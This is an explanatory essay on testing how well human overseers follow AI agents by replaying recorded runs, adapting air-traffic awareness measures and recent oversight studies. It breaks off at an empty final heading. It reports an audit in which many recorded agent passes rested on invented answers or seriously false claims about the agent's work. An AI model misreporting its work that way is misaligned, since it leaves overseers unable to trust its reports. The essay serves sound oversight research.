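# Measuring Human Situational Awareness of AI Agents with Replayed Logs

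## What the test measures and why recorded runs are used

In research on pilots, plant operators and drivers, situational awareness means a person's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. People who oversee AI agents need the same understanding. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools (searching files, sending emails, issuing payments) and acting on the results. A tester can measure how well a person follows this work by replaying a recording whose outcome the tester already knows, pausing at a chosen step and asking questions. There is no standard test of this kind yet, but parts of one exist in aviation and driving research, recent studies of people reading agents' records, and benchmarks in which AI models take the person's place.

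### A refund under the wrong policy

An agent works in the back office of an online retailer. A customer writes that a $240 order came nine days late and asks for the compensation due. At step 9, the agent searches the company's documents and finds two late-delivery policies with almost the same title and different dates. It opens the older one, which grants 20% of the order value instead of the current 10%. Over the next 47 steps, the agent carefully pages through the customer's orders, rules out another customer with the same name, and finds and subtracts an earlier $8 refund. At step 57, it is about to pay $40, but the correct amount is $16 and the payment can't be reversed.

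The story is invented, but its elements come from OpsWorld, a simulated back office that Canale and Soulis (2026) built for *ReplayRCA* to test AI models as supervisors of other agents. In OpsWorld, an outdated policy sits beside the current one, and refunds cannot be reversed. The benchmark centres on 62 failed runs with a median length of 59 steps.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to end. The log is the stored record of the run: messages, reasoning text, tool calls, results and times. The overseer is the person who watches or reviews the work and can approve, stop or correct it. A replay shows the overseer a recorded run in its original order, without running the agent again, and the cut point is the step at which the replay stops and the questions begin. Each question is a probe, and the tester settles its correct answer beforehand. With the cut point just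 before step 57, three probes might look like this:

| Level | Probe | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is happening | Which document did the agent take the refund rate from? | The older of the two policies |
| 2. What it means | Is the pending refund the amount the company owes? | No, it is $24 too high, because a newer policy has replaced the one the agent used |
| 3. What comes next | If nobody steps in, what will the agent do in its remaining steps? | Pay $40, e-mail that figure to the customer and mark the task complete |

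The levels come from human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's 1995 definition of situational awareness, which most later work adopts. They are perceiving the elements of an environment within a span of time and space, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. Each level draws on the one below, and a person can reach one without reaching the next. For example, an overseer may remember which document the agent opened but never notice that the search had listed a newer one.

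Endsley treats awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the process of acquiring it and from the decision that follows. An overseer who answers all three probes correctly may still let the payment through, perhaps because $24 seems too small to dispute. Critics have long called the concept circular because investigators infer a loss of awareness from an operator's wrong action, then use that loss to explain the action. Separating awareness from the decision helps answer this complaint, since the probes are questions about the run and their score does not depend on what the overseer chose to do.

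AI researchers also use "situational awareness" for a separate subject, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested.

### Why supervising automation wears awareness down

Research going back four decades suggests that people who supervise automation do not stay aware of what it is doing without help, so their awareness is worth testing. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked mainly at process plants where computers had taken over routine control and operators watched for trouble. An operator who runs a plant by hand gradually builds up a picture of it from the results of earlier predictions and decisions. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been monitoring has no such picture when an alarm sounds and has to act on very little information.

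Operators also lose attention. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour when little was happening. The classic remedy was to make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge thought this a poor solution because people can copy down figures without taking them in. The job itself is also odd, because a company installs the computer to make better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. At best, the operator can judge whether they look acceptable, and a $40 refund after 56 orderly steps does look acceptable.

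People who have handed a task to automation have trouble taking it back when the automation fails, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with a navigation task in which an expert system, a rule-based advice program, did part of the work and then failed. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control people had kept made a difference, and they thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the task to passively receiving information about it.

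Good results can hide a loss of situational awareness. A review, *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, describes an experiment by Marquez and Cummings in which people did better on the task when the system proposed the route than when they planned it themselves, yet knew significantly less about the situation. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) later described an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware and less likely to be able to take over as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. By this account, an agent that gets nearly every refund right is harder to supervise than one that often makes mistakes.

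A position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, applies all this to agents. An overseer has to keep the agent's goal, current state and earlier actions in mind while text arrives faster than anyone can read it. The agent also keeps asking for permission, and people tire and stop looking at what they approve ("approval fatigue"). They get less practice at the underlying work too, so they become worse at judging it. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also worry that if developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users' approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

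The paper argues from research on earlier automation, studies of people using AI, and developers' accounts of their own work, and reports no experiment of its own. It answers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. That seems right about how hard the job is, but it leaves open how much practice and better tools can help, which a test could measure.

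Direct evidence comes from studying people working with agents, though only over short periods. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants Python tasks and a coding agent. By design, the agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some misread evidence of it. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore separate how attentive people feel, what they visibly do, and whether they find the problem. In interviews with 12 other users, one described long exchanges with an AI system in which the human's replies amounted to "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". Neither confidence nor activity is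 therefore an adequate measure of awareness. The refund error is a silent defect of this kind, and an overseer asked "did you follow that?" would probably answer yes sincerely, even after missing the error.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

Overseers do different jobs, and each makes its own demands on awareness.

An overseer who approves single actions sees a prompt when the agent reaches a sensitive step, and answers yes or no. The prompt signals when to think, but it may include very little about the 56 steps that led there. A run can also contain many such prompts. In Canale and Soulis's benchmark, where an AI model acted as the overseer, runs averaged 17 of these decision points and had as many as 38.

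Watching live means following the run as it happens, able to interrupt at any time but with no signal of which moments matter. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, counts approval prompts as part of this real-time monitoring. The two are worth separating in a test, because someone watching live has to notice without a prompt that something deserves a closer look. They also have to read as much as someone reviewing the run afterward, but under time pressure.

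Reviewing a run afterwards removes the time pressure, but by then the agent has already spent the money. The log can still be dauntingly long. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that produced 90 messages and 7,230 words while answering one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A reviewer who skips the log and checks only the result can miss a faulty method. In the laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off by averaging over all the flies, but it measured only one. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the figures fell within tolerance and the error was visible only in the procedure.

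(Passi and Singh also describe steering, which means setting an agent's limits and instructions before it starts. At that stage there is no run to be aware of.)

The questions a tester can ask depend on the person's job. The level 3 probe about the agent's remaining steps requires a prediction from someone approving or watching the run. A reviewer already has those steps in the log, so projection can only concern effects outside the run, such as whether the customer will dispute a later correction. The jobs may also call on different abilities. Canale and Soulis tested AI models, not people, on live supervision and on diagnosing finished failures, using the same runs for both. They scored each model by how much its one correction raised the agent's chance of success. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosis and the weakest of five at live supervision, where it scored 14.5 points lower.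 People may not show the same gap, but the result is a reason to test them in the job they will hold. A replay can imitate approval by stopping at an approval screen, watching by running at a set pace, and review by opening the whole log at once.

### What a recording offers, and what it gives up

The main advantage of a recorded run is that its outcome is known. If an overseer stops a live refund, nobody learns what the agent would have done next, and it might have checked the policy again. If the overseer lets the refund through, a mistake may surface months later or never. In the recorded run, the $40 went out, and the log shows the e-mail and the completion call that followed. In OpsWorld, a program compares the final refunds with the correct ones to the cent. Knowing the outcome also lets the tester include runs in which the agent made no mistakes. Objections to those runs count as false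 alarms, so an overseer cannot score well by objecting to everything.

Recording also lets every overseer see the same runs. An agent may take a different route each time it attempts a task, so one person watching live may see an easy run and another a hard one. The difference between their scores would then be little evidence of how well either person understood the agent. Canale and Soulis showed each of their AI supervisors the same 87 runs, of which 62 were failures and 25 were successes.

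Mistakes made during a replay do no harm, so the test can use rare and damaging failures. Bainbridge saw the same merit in simulators, which can give practice with an improbable event that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. Bainbridge also noted that still pictures of a control panel are enough for training only when the fault shows in the panel's steady state. Faults that appear as changes over time need a simulator that moves. The refund error is of this second kind, because the screen at step 57 looks fine and the trouble lies in a choice made at step 9. This is a good reason to replay a run in order instead of showing only its last page. A simulator cannot reproduce faults nobody knows about, and an archive of runs has much the same limit, because a test can only draw on failures that somebody has recognised.

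An alternative to recorded runs is to plant errors in real work and see who catches them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such "canaries" as a check on tired overseers, but warn that they are a form of workplace surveillance. Planted errors test people at their ordinary level of attention, which a test session may not. But someone has to make sure that a missed error does no damage, and the surrounding work differs from person to person.

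A fixed set of recorded runs makes comparisons repeatable, whether between people, before and after training, or between two ways of displaying a log. In a small trial in *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about recorded runs in two interfaces. Each person saw one run in each interface, from different tasks so that memory could not carry over, and across the group every run appeared equally often in both. Answers took 90 seconds on average in the new interface and 145 in the old. The sample was small, however, and speed is only one measure of an interface. In the last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people with a redesigned interface found an agent's errors faster and reported more confidence, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Without answers known in advance, the study could not have measured accuracy, and the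 redesign would have looked like a clear success.

However, the overseer of a recorded run cannot change what happens. Someone who objects at step 57 has shown that they saw the problem, but the replay cannot show whether their correction would have worked or whether they would have interrupted a real agent with a real customer waiting. Replay also puts everyone in the passive role that Endsley and Kiris blamed for low awareness, so it may understate what people know when they have been directing the agent themselves. Whether scores carry over to live work therefore has to be tested separately.

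Re-execution restores some of that power by returning the environment to its state before a given step and letting the agent continue from there. Canale and Soulis did this with the corrections their AI supervisors proposed. They ran five continuations from each correction and five from the agent's original action, then measured the difference in success. The method needs an environment that a program can restore exactly, which is possible in a simulated shop but mostly not in a real one. Also, once an overseer's correction takes effect, that overseer is watching a new run whose outcome is unknown, and nobody else has watched the same run to provide a comparison.

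## Choosing how to question the overseer

When a replay reaches its cut point, the tester must decide whether the overseer may keep looking at the log, and whether to score the answers or the response times. Air traffic researchers have argued about both choices since the 1990s. Their evidence comes from people working with radar screens, not from AI models or people reading agents' logs, so it needs some adapting.

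### Freezing, phoning and rating

The best-known technique is Endsley's own, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems* (Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson, 2003) describes how testers use it with air traffic controllers. The tester first works out what a controller needs to know and turns this into questions at all three levels. During a simulation, the tester freezes the traffic at a random moment and blanks every screen, and the controller answers from memory. The controller always starts by marking the position of each aircraft on a map of the sector. The tester scores each answer as right or wrong, with some tolerance for certain figures, and counts unanswered questions as wrong. With an agent's log, the tester would blank the screen just before step 57 and ask the overseer to recall which policy the agent opened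 at step 9.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), developed at the University of Oklahoma, the traffic keeps moving and the screens stay on while an air traffic controller is questioned. A researcher telephones the controller and, once the controller picks up, reads out a question, such as which of two named aircraft is lower, and starts a timer. Most controllers can get the answer right by looking, so the main score is the time they take to give a correct answer. The time they take to pick up the phone separately measures workload, since a busy controller will let it ring. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, SPAM's developers, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), argue that awareness sometimes consists of knowing where to find a fact. For example, a controller need not memorise an aircraft's call sign, but has to know where to look for it when it is time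 to speak to the pilot.

The Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART) has no right answers. After an exercise, people rate three things from 1 to 7: the demand on their attention (D), the supply of attention they had to give (S), and their understanding of the situation (U). A simple formula combines the ratings:

awareness = U − (D − S)

Scores can therefore run from −5 to 13. Suppose one overseer misses the refund error and finds the run easy to follow, so U = 6, D = 2 and S = 6, for a score of 10. Another spots the newer policy in the search results but struggles to work out which policy applies, so U = 4, D = 6 and S = 6, for a score of 4. The overseer who missed the error scores six points higher on SART than the one who was close to finding it.

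Durso and colleagues compared the three techniques on 12 experienced controllers who worked as instructors. Each controlled traffic in three half-hour simulations, with a different technique in each. The researchers rotated which technique was used with which simulation, so that no technique always had the easiest traffic. For SAGAT and SPAM, they asked three questions about the present and three about the future. They then checked the scores against two measures of the controllers' performance, an expert's evaluation and a count of the control actions still to be performed when the simulation ended.

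SART did badly on the second measure. Controllers who reported more understanding left more work unfinished. Durso and colleagues suggest that people may be poor judges of their own understanding, or that the controllers took the word to mean understanding of the present. The second explanation is plausible because something similar happened with SAGAT. Controllers who correctly answered more questions about the future left less work unfinished, but those who correctly answered more questions about the present left more. Four controllers who did well only on the present had 24 actions remaining on average, while two who did well only on the future had 8. Those groups are tiny, but they are a reason not to add up answers about the present and the future as if they measured the same thing.

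Self-ratings have also performed poorly in other research. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, most studies found no significant correlation between SART scores and scores from techniques that ask questions with right answers. This may be because the ratings mainly reflect confidence and workload. SART is easy to run and doesn't interrupt the replay, so a tester might still use it to find out how demanding a replay felt, but should not use it to score awareness.

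### Counting only the facts that matter

SAGAT weights every aircraft equally, including those that need no attention. Hauss and Eyferth (2003), in *Securing future ATM-concepts' safety by measuring situation awareness in ATC*, objected that this assumes the same facts matter at every moment. They found that this assumption does not hold in air traffic control, where controllers organize their picture of the traffic around events. For example, a controller may sensibly forget the altitude of an aircraft that is about to leave the sector with nothing near it.

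Their alternative was SALSA, a German acronym for the awareness of en-route controllers who work with automation. The tester interrupts the simulation often, for example 13 times in 45 minutes. At each stop, the radar picture freezes with one aircraft highlighted, and the controller answers 13 questions about it. Afterwards, experts watch a replay of the session and judge how relevant each item was at that moment. Only correct answers about relevant items count. The controllers handled the traffic live, and only the experts used the replay. SALSA is therefore a precedent for using a recording to decide what to score, but not for testing people on a recording.

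The filter can reverse a result. Hauß, Gauss and Eyferth used both kinds of scoring to evaluate a new division of work between controllers and a planner responsible for several sectors. Under the new arrangement, the SAGAT-based score fell and the SALSA score rose. The developers concluded that controllers knew less overall but more of what they needed, a benefit that standard methods would have missed. But the experts also judged less of the information to be relevant under the new arrangement, so the SALSA score may have risen because controllers had fewer relevant facts to keep track of.

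The same reversal could easily happen with an agent's log. Suppose there are ten questions about the refund run, and four matter at step 57: where the rate came from, whether a newer policy exists, whether the customer has already had a refund, and whether the payment can be reversed. One overseer answers eight of the ten correctly but misses the two about the rate's source and the newer policy. Another answers only five correctly, including all four that matter. Plain scoring gives them 80% and 50%. Counting only the relevant questions gives them 50% and 100%, which much better reflects who was ready to stop the payment.

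Recorded runs also make this scoring easier to do well. Jeannot and colleagues complained that experts in SALSA judge relevance only after the simulation, when the questions have already been asked. With a recorded run, experts can judge relevance before any overseer is tested, so the tester can drop irrelevant questions in advance and apply the same judgements to every overseer. The experts should see the run only up to the cut point. If they know how it ended, they will tend to call a fact relevant because it led to a mistake, which an overseer could not have known at the time.

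### SAGAT against SPAM

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) is the largest comparison of the two question-based techniques, covering 243 studies. Endsley compared their sensitivity, meaning whether scores change when something that should affect awareness changes, such as the display or the level of automation. The review also covers how well scores predict performance and whether the questioning disturbs the task. Endsley found that SAGAT was more sensitive and found little evidence that freezing a simulation harms performance. SPAM, which avoids the freeze to be less disruptive, interfered with people's work more often.

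That result makes sense because nothing happens during a freeze, so the controller can answer a question without taking time away from the traffic. A telephone call adds a second task and makes the score harder to interpret, because a slow answer may come from someone who does not understand the situation or from someone who understands it but is busy with something more urgent. Measuring the time to pick up separately from the time to answer is meant to distinguish these cases, but a controller can pick up promptly and still have to attend to an aircraft while the question is being read.

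Endsley invented SAGAT, so support from other researchers matters. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, which covers 14 systematic reviews and at least 477 primary studies, recommends SAGAT as current best practice because it has the most extensive evidence of validity, though it also reports concerns about SAGAT's practicality. This support is not fully independent, because Endsley's own work is among those reviews. In 2003, Jeannot and colleagues called SAGAT's validity debatable, citing a simulation study by Endsley's team in which SAGAT did no better than SART or a technique resembling SPAM.

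In Durso and colleagues' small study, SAGAT answers and ratings of effort together accounted for 74% of the variation in leftover work, while SPAM response times accounted for about 12%. But for the expert's evaluations, SPAM and a workload rating together accounted for 53% of the variation, while SAGAT accounted for 14%. The exact percentages aren't very reliable, because the study had only 12 people and used a statistical procedure that picks whichever predictors fit best. The SPAM score that helped predict the expert's evaluations was the number of correct answers about the present, not how quickly the controllers gave them.

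Part of the dispute is about how to define awareness, and more data will not settle that. Endsley treats awareness as knowledge in a person's head, so the tester should take away the display and check what the person remembers. Durso and colleagues think a person can rely on a well-organised display for some of the information, so someone who can find a fact immediately is as aware as someone who remembers it. Which view suits an overseer depends on whether they will have the log open, and time to read it, when they have to decide.

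### Memory and knowing where to look

Critics have long complained that SAGAT tests memory. Hiding the display does make questions harder to answer, since Durso and colleagues' controllers got fewer right under SAGAT than under SPAM. Endsley replies that people who understand a situation don't forget it as soon as the display is hidden. In experiments Endsley published in 1995, pilots' answers showed no sign of getting worse five or six minutes into a freeze. The controllers' SAGAT answers also tracked the amount of work they left undone, which would be unlikely if SAGAT tested only memory.

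However, logs strain memory more than radar screens do, because they are full of order numbers, file names and amounts that no sensible overseer would try to memorise. A tester who hides the log and asks for the order number of the earlier $8 refund will mostly be measuring memory rather than oversight. It is fairer to ask whether the agent has allowed for an earlier refund, because an overseer who had understood this would be unlikely to forget it within a minute. Testers can therefore address much of the memory objection by choosing what to ask about.

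The complaint about people who know where to look is harder to dismiss, because people can search a log. An overseer may have forgotten the policy's title but remember that the agent found it near the start, and be able to open that step in seconds. With a blank screen, the overseer gets no credit for this. Leaving the log open can give the overseer too much credit, because they learn from the question what to search for. Someone who never wondered about the refund rate can hear a question about it, search for "refund", find the older policy and notice the newer one beside it. The answer is correct, but the overseer learned it only after the question and would have let the payment through.

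SPAM uses response time to distinguish someone who already knew the answer from someone who had to look it up. That is plausible at a radar screen, where controllers in Durso and colleagues' study took about four seconds to answer. Answers about recorded agent runs took far longer in the AgentGUI trial. Over a minute or two, differences in reading speed, log length and search box quality can easily outweigh the time saved by already knowing the answer, so response time is a much weaker sign of awareness in a long log.

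Researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration tried a compromise called SAVANT, which leaves the simulation running, highlights the aircraft being asked about and hides only the data that would answer the question. Jeannot and colleagues report that it was less useful than expected in one later simulation, and that controllers found the separate answering screen disruptive. The idea may suit agent logs better, because a replay can pause without harm. A tester could leave the list of steps on screen but hide the contents of each step. The overseer would then have to say which step to open, which directly tests whether they know where to look.

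### Questions that change what people notice

A question can also change what the overseer pays attention to. An overseer asked at step 20 where the refund rate came from will probably watch the policies for the rest of the run, and so will look more aware at step 57.

*Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) tested this on 50 psychology students with no experience of air traffic control. The students directed simulated traffic for 16 minutes, and every two minutes a researcher phoned all but a control group with three yes-or-no questions. One group was asked only about what was happening, another only about what it meant, a third only about what would come next, and a fourth got a mixture. The questions affected how the students handled the traffic, and the effect depended on the kind of question. Most of these effects did not carry over to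 a second scenario, where everyone got the mixture. Only the students who had practised predicting what came next kept the strategy they had developed.

These were novices, who had more to learn from a question than an experienced controller would, and earlier results are mixed. Of the studies the paper cites, one found that performance dipped shortly after a SPAM question, two found no interference, and another found that the content of a question had no consistent effect on how people handled later events. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but a tester using recorded runs can easily avoid most of it by ending each run at its first set of questions and moving on to another. Researchers stop a simulation with live controllers several times because it is expensive to set up, whereas starting another recorded run takes only the overseer's time.

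A direct question can change people's reports even when it comes too late to change what they notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The instructions gave the system's accuracy as 96%, but the researchers had edited the advice so that it was right 90% of the time in the first ten cases, then 60%, then 50%, and never in the last ten. In those final cases, the sound also did not match the picture of it.

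After the session, 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers explicitly asked about changes, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed some. A tester who asked only the explicit question would have concluded that three times as many people were aware.

Both questions came after the last heart sound, so neither could have affected how anyone listened. The direct question may have reminded some physicians of a suspicion they had not thought worth mentioning, but it may also have suggested the answer. The trial cannot separate these effects because no group worked with a system that stayed reliable. Without such a group, we don't know how many physicians would have reported a decline that never happened. In a replay test, the tester should therefore ask an open question first ("Is there anything about this run that concerns you?"), record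 the answer, and only then ask about particular facts. The tester should also ask the same questions about runs without problems, where agreeing that something looked wrong is a false alarm.

The trial also tested whether physicians would notice the decline more often if they judged each case themselves first. Half of them classified each sound before seeing the system's advice, and could then change their answer. They were no better at noticing the decline: when asked directly, 33.3% said they had seen it, against 41.7% of those who saw the advice first. They also classified fewer of the last ten cases correctly, 52% against 65%. Answering a question about each case evidently did not lead physicians to ask whether the system itself was failing. A tester should not assume that routine questions about an agent's steps will alert overseers to every other problem in a run, or keep them alert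 in real work.

### Awareness that people cannot put into words

All these techniques except SART assume that people can report what they know, but a driver may brake for a car whose position they could not have reported a second earlier. In the 1990s, Leo Gugerty showed people animated traffic scenes in a driving simulator and compared how well they recalled the positions of nearby cars with how well they responded to hazards. Better recall tended to go with better responses, which suggests that drivers could report much of the knowledge they were using.

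Durso and colleagues got less reassuring results when they ran two further simulations with planted errors, such as a pilot reading an instruction back wrongly, and recorded which ones the controllers caught. The controllers caught about half. When they worked alone, none of their SAGAT, SPAM or SART scores predicted how many errors they would catch. When they worked with a partner, correct SAGAT answers about the present accounted for 20% of the variation in how many they caught. The study could easily have missed a real connection, because the scores came from separate simulations and only four errors counted in each simulation with planted errors. Even so, it doesn't support using answers to questions as a substitute for seeing whether someone catches a mistake.

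The physicians' behaviour raises the same doubt. The AI system was wrong in all of the last ten cases, so physicians had to overrule it to be correct. They were right 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, yet only 37.5% of them later said they had noticed a decline. Some may have sensed that the system was unreliable without being able to say so. More simply, they may have disagreed with it about individual heart sounds and never added up the disagreements. The second explanation fits Endsley's levels well, since these physicians would have perceived the individual cases without grasping what they meant together.

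A replay can cover both possibilities if the overseer decides before answering questions. Someone who refuses the $40 refund because "something about the policy looks off" has noticed something that a question about document titles might miss. If another overseer approves the refund and then correctly names the older policy, they knew the fact but either didn't see its importance or saw it and let the payment through anyway. The tester should record the decision and the answers as separate results, because an overseer who knew about the older policy may need different help from one who never noticed it.

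### A rule for agent logs

While overseers are deciding, they should have everything they would have on the real job. Once they have decided, the tester should hide the log if the job depends on what they already know, and leave it open if the job consists of looking things up. In either case, accuracy should be the main score.

| Job | Log during the decision | Log during the questions | Main score | Use of response time |
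|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving single actions | As much as the real approval screen offers | Hidden | Correct answers | None |
| Watching live | Runs at a set pace | Hidden | Correct answers | None; record separately when the overseer objects |
| Reviewing afterwards | Open | Open | Correct answers within a time limit | Secondary, for correct answers only |

For approval, the replay stops at the payment screen. If the real product lets people scroll back through earlier steps, the replay should too. This answers most of the complaint about people who know where to look, because they can look before they decide and use what they learn to answer the questions. After they decide, the tester hides the log and asks the open question, then the specific ones. If the log stayed visible, an overseer who approved the refund without checking could find the newer policy only because a question mentioned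 it. The time taken to approve is worth recording, but it is a weak measure of awareness, since a quick "yes" can come from understanding or from habit.

The same order works for watching live, except that the replay should stop without warning. If it stops only at suspicious moments, overseers will learn that a pause means trouble.

A reviewer's job is to find things in a finished log, so blanking the screen during questions would test memory, which the job does not require. With the log open, questions about what happened become tests of search, so most of the weight should go to questions about what the events mean. The most important question is an open one that asks the reviewer only to review the run, because it tests whether they can find the problem unaided. Asking whether the agent used the current policy gives away part of the answer. A time limit keeps the test realistic, since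 almost anyone could find the error with unlimited time.

Response time is most useful for comparing similar conditions, such as two displays of the same log, or the same reviewers before and after training. Even then, the tester should report accuracy beside it, because people can answer faster by checking less, and a display that encouraged this would look like an improvement if judged by time alone.

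## Selecting recorded runs and establishing the correct answers

A tester needs recorded runs to ask overseers about and correct answers to score their responses against. The log supplies some of these answers, such as which policy the agent opened at step 9. But it can't show whether the agent would pay $40 again if rerun from the same point, and it may omit some of what the agent's programs did.

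### From a job to a set of runs

Whoever selects the runs should first describe the work being overseen: the kinds of task, the agents and tools, and whether the overseer approves, watches or reviews. Otherwise the test will represent whichever failures were easiest to collect. Canale and Soulis's simulated shop has three kinds of task: compensation for late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. The agents almost never failed consistently on damaged stock, so all 62 failures in the benchmark come from the other two, and a company could not use them to test the staff who check stock write-offs. One agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62.

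The tester can then group the available runs by kind of task, difficulty and length, and draw at random within each group, because picking runs by hand tends to favour dramatic failures. Limiting how many runs come from one source also helps. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, took at most one case from each real coding session they collected for AgentMonBench, a benchmark in which AI models monitor coding agents. Where failures are rare, the tester will have to include more of them than overseers normally see, which may affect how well scores predict performance on the job.

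Failing and sound runs should be about equally long, because length can give away the outcome. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) measured this in 660 runs by customer-service agents in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. In a random pair of one failing and one sound run, the failing run has the longer transcript 74% of the time in airline tasks but only 46% of the time in retail tasks. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 376 coding runs in *CatchBench*, and the failed runs tended to be shorter. Because the pattern differs between tasks, the tester has to match lengths within each kind of task. Length also affects difficulty, at least for AI models. Sun and colleagues tested three models, which on average found a correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third.

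Canale and Soulis matched their 25 successful runs to the failures by kind of task and difficulty, but could not match them by agent. Eighteen of the successes came from an agent that produced none of the failures, so they had to check separately whether supervisors were recognising the agent. A better pair is one successful and one failed attempt by the same agent at the same task, and such pairs are fairly easy to find. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt 87 professional tasks five times each. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time, so the other 12 had both a pass and a failure.

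The tester also has to check that runs recorded as successes are sound. Sediqin and colleagues audited 84 recorded passes by five agents. They checked whether the benchmark's grading program would award the pass again, whether the agent had worked out the answer rather than merely written it down, whether it had avoided seriously false claims about its work, and whether the result held over five attempts. Only 19 passes (23%) met all four conditions. A replay test doesn't need the last condition, because a run can be sound even if the agent's next attempt fails. But a tester who trusts a recorded pass with an invented answer would count an overseer's correct objection as a false alarm.

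### Where to stop the replay

The most important cut points come just before irreversible actions, because they are the overseer's last chance to prevent harm. In Canale and Soulis's shop, the irreversible actions are refunds, cancellations, e-mails, stock adjustments and the final call that declares the task complete.

So that a pause does not give away trouble, some replays should stop at uneventful moments, and some failing runs should stop before anything has gone wrong. The refund run could provide three different tests:

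| Run | Cut point | State of the run | Right reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | Step 6, before the policy search | No mistake yet | No objection |
| Failing | Step 30, while the agent pages through orders | The agent is relying on the older policy | Object, although nothing on the screen looks unusual |
| Failing | Just before step 57 | A wrong payment is pending | Object |
| Sound | Just before a correct payment | No mistake | Approve |
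| Sound | An uneventful step | No mistake | No objection |

Since each replay ends at its first set of questions, different groups of overseers can see the same run with different cut points.

At every cut point, the log so far must contain enough evidence to answer the probes. In the refund run, the search results at step 9 listed the newer policy, so an attentive overseer could have noticed it. If the search had returned only the older policy, the overseer would have needed outside knowledge to spot the error. Sun and colleagues excluded cases like this, where the evidence for a problem appeared only later.

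Many failures have no single moment when the run goes wrong. Naagarajan and Streif searched 596 failed runs for the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. They found one in only 66 runs (11%). The rate was about 2% in retail tasks and nearly 40% in airline tasks. In the other runs, the agent gave up or handed the customer to a person while the task was still achievable. For these failures, a sensible cut point is just before the agent ends the run, with a probe about what it has left undone.

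### One ending is one sample

The correct answers to most probes about the past and present don't depend on how the run ended. The agent opened the older policy, and the company owes $16, whatever happens next. But the correct answer to a probe about the agent's next steps comes from the recorded ending, which may have been due to chance. If the agent would recheck the policy before paying in half of its attempts, an overseer who predicts a recheck has understood the agent as well as one who predicts immediate payment.

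Agents often behave differently when they repeat a task. Sediqin and colleagues ran five agents on the same 50 tasks five times each and graded every attempt as a pass, a partial success or a failure. The grade changed between attempts on 18% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, the steadiest agent, and on 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Recorded passes tended to be the agent's better attempts and recorded failures its worse ones, so a tester who picks runs by their outcome will collect some lucky successes and some unlucky failures. These rates are uncertain, since Sonnet's was 25% in a separate series of attempts on 87 tasks.

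Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, tried to reproduce 536 failures by teams of AI agents. They set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. The same failure recurred in only 68% of full reruns, and only 41% of the failures recurred in all three reruns. Some of this variation comes from the agent and some from its surroundings, such as a website that has changed. To isolate the agent's part, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses simulated tools that always return the same result for the same request. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that a remote model service may respond differently to the same request even when the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, is fixed.

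Finding out what else an agent might have done requires running it again. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a report by the developer of a recorder for agent runs, calls running an agent again later "a new experiment, not a reproduction". It can also be dangerous. *Belayer* (2026), which describes a recovery system for agents in training, warns that repeating old actions may duplicate their lasting effects. In a real shop, the agent could send a second refund. Replaying a log to an overseer avoids these problems.

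*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a safer procedure. For every step before the chosen point, the system returns the stored model reply or tool result without calling the model or the tool. It then restores the agent's files from a saved copy before letting the agent act for real. This requires a detailed log. For each model call, AgentRewind stores the messages sent, the settings, the descriptions of the available tools and the reply. For each tool call, it stores the tool's name, the inputs, the result and any error. A tester who may want to re-execute runs later has to set up this recording before the runs start.

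### Testing an ending by re-execution

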